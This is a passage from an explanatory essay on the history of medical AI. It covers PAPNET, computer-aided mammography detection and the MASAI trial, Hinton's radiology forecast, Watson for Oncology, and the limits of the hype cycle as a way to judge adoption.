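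By then Neuromedical, which would have had to cut the price, had almost ceased to exist. The *Asset Purchase Agreement* (1999), which it signed with its competitor AutoCyte on 25 March, states that Neuromedical intended to file for bankruptcy because of continuing losses. In Vivo reports a sale price of about $12 million, 3% of the earlier valuation. The *Lancet* published Bosanquet's results a month after the agreement. On 1 May Kmietowicz (1999), in *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing*, reported in the *BMJ* that PAPNET could be in use in Britain by the end of the year. A later randomised trial by Irwig and colleagues, published in 2004, also found PAPNET as accurate as manual reading. The AAFP's *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears*, a digest for American family doctors, advised choosing between the two on cost, although few laboratories had the choice by that time.

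Laboratories were still open to automation. AutoPap, a competing machine from NeoPath, cost $8 to $12 a slide and ran in the laboratory, while PAPNET cost $30 to $40 and required sending slides away, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*. AutoPap also won FDA approval for first readings, which PAPNET never got. The Dark Report, a laboratory newsletter, reported in November 1998 that two of the largest American customers, Kaiser Permanente and SmithKline Beecham's laboratories, had signed national contracts for AutoPap. Other laboratories bought ThinPrep, which spreads the cells in a thin, clean layer that is easier to read. Titus (2006), in *How Pap test automation is playing out*, describes the many companies that replaced manual reading, including the maker of a test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

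Not all the successors had better evidence. Nieminen, Kotaniemi-Talonen and colleagues (2007) observed in *Randomized evaluation trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer* that new ways of reading smears seemed to enter routine use without randomised trials, and ran one themselves.

### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader. The first such system for mammograms was the ImageChecker, from R2 Technology in California. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how a laser scanner turned the X-ray film into a digital image, which the software searched for specks of calcium and for masses. It put a triangle where three or more bright points lay within about 2.5 mm. It marked masses with an asterisk, finding them by tracing changes in brightness around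 their edges and any spokes radiating from them. A neural network trained on mammograms with known diagnoses helped to identify which features were likely to be cancer.

The radiologist was supposed to read the film first, then switch on the marks and look again at the marked places. The FDA (1998) announced the approval that June and said, based on the manufacturer's data, that the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The head of R2 told Hardin that the system could find about 80% of the cancers that radiologists missed, which would be 16 of the 20 missed in every 100, rather than the roughly 8 implied by the FDA's figures.

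Approval by itself did not create much demand. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that American radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Congress had by then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and by 2012 they used it on 83% of all screening mammograms in a large group of registries. Medicare then paid about $7 an examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

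### What the marks did in practice

A large study of everyday use appeared in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the ImageChecker during that time. This is what changed at those seven:

| Per 10,000 mammograms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 1,010 | 1,320 |
| Biopsies | 147 | 176 |
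| Invasive cancers found | 30 | 26 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found | 12 | 16 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells that have not left the milk duct, and some cases would never become dangerous. The number of cancers found hardly changed, but the share that were ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28% to 37%, which was barely statistically significant (P = 0.049). The evidence that callbacks and biopsies increased is much stronger (P < 0.001 for both). Across all 43 facilities, the AUC of the readings was 0.919 without the software and 0.871 with it.

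Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in sensitivity. The radiologists were also new to the software's marks. A follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, which NEJM Clinician summarises, found much less harm. Callbacks rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 newer, digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. They adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram.

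| | With the software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Given the uncertainty in the sensitivities, the change could be anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 1. The gain of 8 points announced in 1998 is far outside that range. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result.

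It is less clear whether the software did harm. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Radiologists may relax about areas the software has left unmarked, and Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers more often overlooked visible lesions that had no mark. But the comparison of the 107 radiologists was a subgroup analysis in an observational study, and they may have switched the software on for the harder cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

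Some arithmetic in the same paper explains why software that could find cancers did not help radiologists find them. Radiologists detect four or five cancers per 1,000 women. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would add one more, but it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who spent five seconds on each would need three to six hours to find that one cancer. One who dismissed 99% of the false marks would still act on 20 to 40 of them, about the same as the rise in callbacks in 2007 (31 per 1,000). Radiologists had to learn to ignore the marks to keep false alarms down, and they would then ignore some correct ones too.

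### MASAI

The best evidence on newer software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of a system based on a deep network. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this routine or screening in which the AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas, as the older software had.

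Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. Screening 100 women took about 112 readings instead of 200, so roughly one woman in eight still had two readers.

The main outcome took longer. It was the number of interval cancers, those that appear after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. They tend to be aggressive, and they are a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because finding a harmless cancer doesn't reduce them. The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* reading:

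| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The university describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI routine is not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers set in advance, and it did so by a small margin. Confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 women in each group, by the formula used earlier for chest pain.

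The evidence for better sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screening and interval together, that screening found. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been caught at a later stage in the next round, and treating those early may well help. Others might never have caused trouble. If early detection is the main explanation, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round.

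Even with these doubts, the result is much better than any the older software achieved in American practice. Three things had changed, and the trial cannot fully separate their effects.

The model was the most obvious change. The ImageChecker looked for features its designers had chosen, such as three bright points close together. A deep network can also use patterns that nobody specified, as in the Swedish study of blocked arteries.

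The procedure also changed. In America the marks gave radiologists an extra task after they had finished reading. In MASAI the score reduced the work and directed second readings to the women most likely to need one. An earlier trial suggests that the procedure matters even with an older model. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one British reader with the older software could match two without it, among 31,057 women. The single reader found nearly as many cancers but called back slightly more women. Software of this kind had added nothing to American radiologists' readings, but it could apparently do much of a second reader's job in Britain.

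The third change was randomisation, which makes the result more credible but does not improve the software. The women in MASAI's two groups differed only by chance, so radiologists could not have skewed the comparison by reserving the software for breasts that were difficult to assess, as they might have in Lehman's study.

To find out how much of the improvement came from the model, researchers would need a trial in which the usual two readers saw the new AI's marks on some women's mammograms, while other women's mammograms went through triage without the marks. The answer would matter most in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to eliminate.

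### Why one spread and the other did not

PAPNET disappeared even though a trial had found it as sensitive as conventional screening in well under half the time. Use of computer-aided detection in mammography kept rising for years after the first of several large studies showed no benefit. If adoption had depended on benefit to patients, nearly the opposite should have happened.

FDA approval cannot explain the difference, since both products had it. The FDA had judged whether each device could help a reader find more abnormalities, but not whether the additional findings were worth the price. The terms of approval did matter, however. PAPNET was approved for rechecks alone, so laboratories could only lose time and money by using it, while AutoPap's broader approval gave its maker something better to sell.

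Payment explains more. A clinic that bought an ImageChecker got a fee for every mammogram it ran through it, whether or not the marks helped anyone, while a laboratory that bought PAPNET usually had to find a patient willing to pay. The timing also fits, since use was below 5% before Medicare raised its payment and 74% six years later. However, clinics were switching from film to digital mammography in the same years, which made the software much easier to run. Comparing the United States with countries that went digital without paying a separate fee would help to show how much of the increase was due to payment.

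Buyers took some account of evidence. Laboratories and insurers that turned down PAPNET for rechecks were probably right, and the 1998 studies supported them. If there was a mistake, it was that nobody got the chance to use PAPNET for first readings at a lower price. Buyers responded to costs when they had to pay them. With mammograms, clinics chose the software but insurers paid for it, without seeing whether it worked.

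Joshua Fenton, who led the 2007 study, argued in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* that Congress should stop the payments, and that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice. The objection is that such studies are slow and need many users, and a product without reimbursement will not attract them. Sweden's experience is only partly reassuring, because many regions began adopting AI reading before the interval-cancer results came out, although they did have the trial's earlier findings.

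Medicare could have avoided the dilemma in 2002 by paying for the software at first only in randomly chosen facilities. The 2007 study estimated that a reliable test of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software. The figures in Lehman's paper imply that American women have about 31 million screening mammograms a year, so the test would have needed about nine days of national screening.

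## Do the early failures tell us anything about today's medical AI?

The networks of the 1990s were tiny by current standards, so their history may no longer matter. One view is that the idea behind them was right and they lacked only data and computing power. Another is that the main obstacles were in hospitals and in the evidence, and that those obstacles remain.

### The case that present systems are different

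Baxt trained the 1991 heart-attack network on 351 patients. CheXNet, a 2017 network for detecting pneumonia, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays. With that many examples, researchers can set aside thousands for testing, so they no longer have to test on only a dozen tumours. CheXNet can also classify a new X-ray in under a second on a single consumer graphics card, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress.

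The inputs have changed too. Most early medical networks worked on tables of findings. This caused two of their main weaknesses, because networks have the least advantage over regression on such data and a doctor had to fill in the table. Current systems can avoid both by reading the scan or the clinical notes directly. AI Consult, for example, used notes that clinicians were already typing.

People who dismiss current AI as hype also have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached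 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench. So the evidence for underestimation is strong but comes mostly from tests whose answers a computer can check. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment yet.

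### The case that the old obstacles remain

In 1991, researchers in medical AI were already asking why hardly anyone studied their systems in routine use and why the systems were so hard to move between hospitals. Shortliffe recalls the answers in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*: the systems could disrupt doctors' work, hospitals had no common standards for terms or for connecting software, and people distrusted what they had not invented themselves. Making a model more accurate does not solve any of these problems.

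Shortliffe also remembers people overselling AI in the early 1970s, the late 1980s and the early 1990s. The methods changed over those years from expert rules to networks that learned from data, but routine use stayed rare. If different technologies run into the same difficulty, the cause is probably partly outside the technology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a more general version of this argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. Their medical example is drug development, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, making discovery ten times faster would shorten the whole process by only 30%, from 12 years to 8.4.

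Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who name an obstacle and stop there, and they want to know how to make drug testing faster, so they are not arguing that hospitals and regulators should stay as they are. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even electricity and the internet were "normal" in this sense, so AI could be normal and still have enormous effects.

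Todd and Shortliffe may both be right, because Todd's evidence is about what AI can do and Shortliffe's is about what hospitals do with it. Their views would conflict if AI became capable enough to remove the other obstacles, for example by connecting itself to any hospital's records or designing much faster trials. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles "technological determinism". Two well-known forecasts about medicine help to test these views because they covered both the technology and its effects.

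### What Geoffrey Hinton predicted

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation in the 1980s, spoke in 2016 at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Data Skeptic reports. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he went on, according to the transcript in *Is the Singularity Near*. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

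Hinton's statement contained a forecast that AI would be better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest, and a piece of advice. The advice also depended on hospitals using the AI and then needing fewer radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, similarly considers the forecast to be within Hinton's expertise but thinks the advice depended on much that was outside it.

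Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar prediction in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the same year, writing that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of the pathologists who examine tissue. But The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* soon used radiology to argue that AI would change the work without making people redundant.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that his claim had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis, according to Stempniak in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. He still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong only about the timing. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

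In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton called the forecast "way early" and gave two reasons why it was bad. The first was that cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. The second was that he had pictured all radiologists as being like one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

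Hinton also described the original remark as a lecture at a hospital rather than a public statement. He told the *New Yorker* writer Siddhartha Mukherjee, "I said this at a hospital. It did not go down too well" (*AI versus MD*, 2017). He seems to have made the remark on two occasions, and the famous version comes from the conference, which was filmed.

### Can AI read scans better than radiologists?

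Hinton's forecast came true early on some narrow tasks. Mousa reports that in 2017, a year after the forecast, CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, companies had models that beat radiologists on test sets for hundreds of diseases.

Radiologists have to notice anything wrong in any scan they read, but most of the products on the market in 2025 looked for one finding in one type of image. About 60% of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for a minority of American scans. A radiologist would have needed dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

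Accuracy could also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital, the same problem Kennedy and Harrison had encountered with chest pain. One reason is that developers often leave blurred scans and doubtful diagnoses out of the training data, so the models are trained on easier cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

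These limits are shrinking. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some systems can now draft preliminary interpretations and suggest diagnoses, which is much closer to the whole job of reading a scan. The MASAI trial tested an AI system in real mammogram screening, though radiologists still read every image. Hinton was therefore right about a growing number of tasks but too early about reading scans in general.

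Even a program that is better than doctors on average doesn't have to work alone. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists who find 90%. If the two miss nodules independently, together they would miss only 0.5% (5% × 10%).

That gain exists only if radiologists keep searching and choose correctly when their findings differ from the computer's. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast specialists who saw a computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without marks found 68%. Wu worries that trainees in particular may never learn to recognise AI's mistakes if it does the difficult part of every reading from the start, and recommends that they read each scan themselves before seeing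 the AI's answer.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

The advice to stop training radiologists turned out badly. These American figures come from Mousa, Knowable Magazine and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
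| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
| Training posts | A record 1,208 in 2025 |
| Radiologists who use AI at all | 48% (2024 estimate) |
| AI devices cleared by the FDA | About 1,400 by early 2026, three quarters of them for radiology |

Knowable Magazine also reports a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. That is about 8% a decade, slightly slower than the recent growth.

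One reason for the growth is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, taught, and discussed results with other doctors. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the study counted meals as part of the day and that its average included radiologists who teach or perform procedures. For a radiologist who mostly reads scans, the share would be higher.

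The other reason is demand. If the rest of the work grows in line with the number of scans, then:

radiologists needed = (1 + growth in scans) × (1 − share of time saved)

The table shows how much the number of scans would have to grow to keep every radiologist employed. The 60% in the second row is an invented figure for someone who mostly reads scans.

| Share of time spent reading | If AI halves reading time | If AI does all the reading |
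|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 56% |
| 60% | 43% | 150% |

Growth on that scale has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, just above the 56% in the first row. Faster reading doesn't explain all of that rise, because faster scanners and other changes contributed too. If AI had done all the reading, as in the second row, the same growth would not have saved every radiologist's job.

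Payment and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because a single fault could harm many patients. Under such rules, a radiologist would still have to sign every report even if the program were perfect, so we can't judge the programs' accuracy from the employment figures.

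Radiology's survival is weaker evidence about other jobs than Gans suggests. Gans argues that it should make us more confident about them, because radiology looked like the job AI would threaten first. But jobs with inelastic demand and no licensing rules have less protection. Hinton gives call centres as an example, since people will not make many more complaints just because someone answers them faster.

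The figures also do not show that AI has solved hospitals' problems. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who were piloting or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that AI was not yet doing enough to relieve heavy workloads and bottlenecks. Reading scans faster is also little help when there are too few technologists to perform them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites an estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, about 600 fewer than expected for its size.

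Following Hinton's advice would have been harmful. American radiologists train for five years after medical school. If programmes had taken nobody after 2016, the country would have missed five years of new radiologists by 2026, or about 5,500 people at 1,100 a year. That is nearly three quarters of the radiologist jobs now advertised.

A radiology trainee wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Interest later recovered, and the number of American medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*.

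### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon marketed it as a tool against cancer. From 2012, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped to train Watson for Oncology, a program that used a patient's details to sort treatments into those recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer, starting with leukaemia.

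Watson relied mainly on methods other than neural networks. The quiz version combined more than 100 techniques for analysing text and used logistic regression to weigh their results. The cancer version depended heavily on the treatments that Sloan Kettering's specialists preferred. In this respect it was closer to MYCIN than to Baxt's networks, which learned from patients' outcomes.

MD Anderson's project was separate from the Sloan Kettering product. University of Texas auditors found that it had cost about $62 million by 2016, and the hospital had still not used it to treat patients. The hospital had moved to a new electronic record system, and nobody had connected the Watson software to it. The auditors criticised how the hospital had bought and managed the project but gave no opinion on whether the software worked. This failure therefore supports Shortliffe's account of organisations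 more than any conclusion about the software's accuracy.

The Sloan Kettering product had problems with the advice itself. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, Watson suggested a treatment including bevacizumab, which can cause severe bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who already had severe bleeding. Sloan Kettering said this was a test, not advice for a real patient, and STAT did not report that anyone was harmed.

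According to the presentations, specialists had trained the program on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. De Dombal's team in Leeds had learned more than forty years earlier that real patients' records worked better.

IBM sold Watson to dozens of hospitals without a trial showing that patients lived longer or better with it. Its supporters could cite studies of how often its recommendations matched those of doctors. At Manipal Hospitals in India, they matched the recommendations of a panel of cancer specialists for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients. A matching recommendation doesn't change treatment, so at most about 45 of these patients could have been treated differently because of Watson. The study could not show whether the different treatment would have been better.

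IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies for its Watson Health business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of that business's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The sale covered much more than the cancer program, so the loss does not measure how badly that program failed.

Defenders of current AI can fairly answer the complaint about bad advice by pointing out that a large language model of 2026 interprets medical records far better than Watson did. But the complaint about evidence still applies, because researchers have evaluated very few of the AI devices now on the market for their effects on patients' health.

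### Does the hype cycle explain these failures?

People often describe such episodes as a hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, introduced the idea in 1995. It is a curve of expectations over time with five stages:

1. A breakthrough attracts attention.
2. Expectations rise to an inflated peak.
3. They collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint.
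4. They recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for.
5. They level off as it enters routine use.

Used as a forecast, the curve implies that disappointment is temporary. Someone who believed it in 1999 would have expected PAPNET, or a very similar system, to recover.

Many technologies do not go through excitement and disappointment and then reach widespread use. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) estimated that only about a fifth do, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough of disappointment never come out. A trough is therefore a slightly bad sign. If both estimates describe the same group of technologies, about half never enter the trough. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts and found that many technologies appeared on them only once.

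The products in this history do not fit the curve well either. Neuromedical's value fell by 97% between 1995 and 1999, and PAPNET never recovered. Use of computer-aided detection for mammograms kept growing for years after the disappointing results, which is nearly the reverse of what the curve predicts. Mousa reports that Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018. Computer reading of ECGs became routine in much of the world without a well-known collapse.

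Medical paper counts are another possible test. If interest in neural networks had followed the curve, the number of papers should have peaked in the 1990s and then dropped. Dybowski's count rose from 2 in 1990 to 473 in 1998. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt found 3,101 papers between January 1993 and March 2000, or about 430 a year. These counts show a steep rise and no trough by 1998, although Wyatt and others had already published strong criticism. The counts end too early to rule out a later fall.

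Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of expectations. Researchers can keep publishing about a method that hospitals have lost interest in, and a critical paper counts as much as an enthusiastic one. The curve's vertical axis has no units, so its defenders can always choose another measure that fits.

People who apply the hype cycle can also choose what counts as one technology. PAPNET, taken alone, failed for good. Neural networks as a whole recovered strongly, but they had also been through an earlier boom and collapse in the 1950s and 1960s, which doesn't fit a curve with only one peak. The hype cycle is a useful reminder that early excitement often fades, but a hospital can't use it to predict whether a disappointing product will improve.

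### Too much confidence and too much doubt

It is more useful to ask what each forecaster got wrong:

| Forecast or judgement | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| PAPNET never misses a smear with cancerous cells (company tests, 1990) | It missed 3% of abnormal smears in the test for the FDA and 18% in a British trial | Overconfidence about accuracy |
| Marks on mammograms will raise detection from 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88 (1998) | Large studies of everyday use found no gain | Overconfidence about benefit |
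| Watson will help to eradicate cancer (2013) | MD Anderson never treated patients with it | Overconfidence about benefit |
| AI will do better than radiologists within five or ten years (2016) | True of many single tasks, but not of the whole job by 2021 | Overconfidence about timing |
| Neural networks are a dead end (many researchers after 1969) | Backpropagation made it practical to train hidden layers | Too much doubt |
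| AI will not solve a Millennium-level problem until about 2054 (2024 survey) | It seems to have solved one in 2026, with formal validation still to come | Probably too much doubt |

In his advice about training, Hinton misjudged how better image reading would affect the demand for radiologists, a mistake that does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The advice could have been wrong even if the accuracy forecast had come true on time.

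The two cases of excessive doubt were about what AI could do, while several of the cases of overconfidence were about what would happen once people used it. This fits the view that Todd and Shortliffe are both right, about different things. But six famous examples are not a fair sample, because people remember spectacular mistakes and forget forecasts that were roughly correct. In 2019, for instance, Shortliffe predicted that AI would change radiologists' work but probably not replace them, which has held up well so far.

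A fairer test would need forecasts written down in advance, with a separate prediction for each step. For radiology, forecasters could predict when AI will read a random sample of all scans more accurately than radiologists, when hospitals will let it report half of their scans on its own, and how many radiologists will be employed five years after that. They could also predict whether a randomised trial will find fewer deaths or serious missed diagnoses with AI. If AI becomes more accurate than radiologists on schedule, but hospitals let it report alone many years later than predicted, that would support Kapoor and colleagues. If hospitals change almost as soon as the AI is good enough, the history of the 1990s will have been a poor guide.
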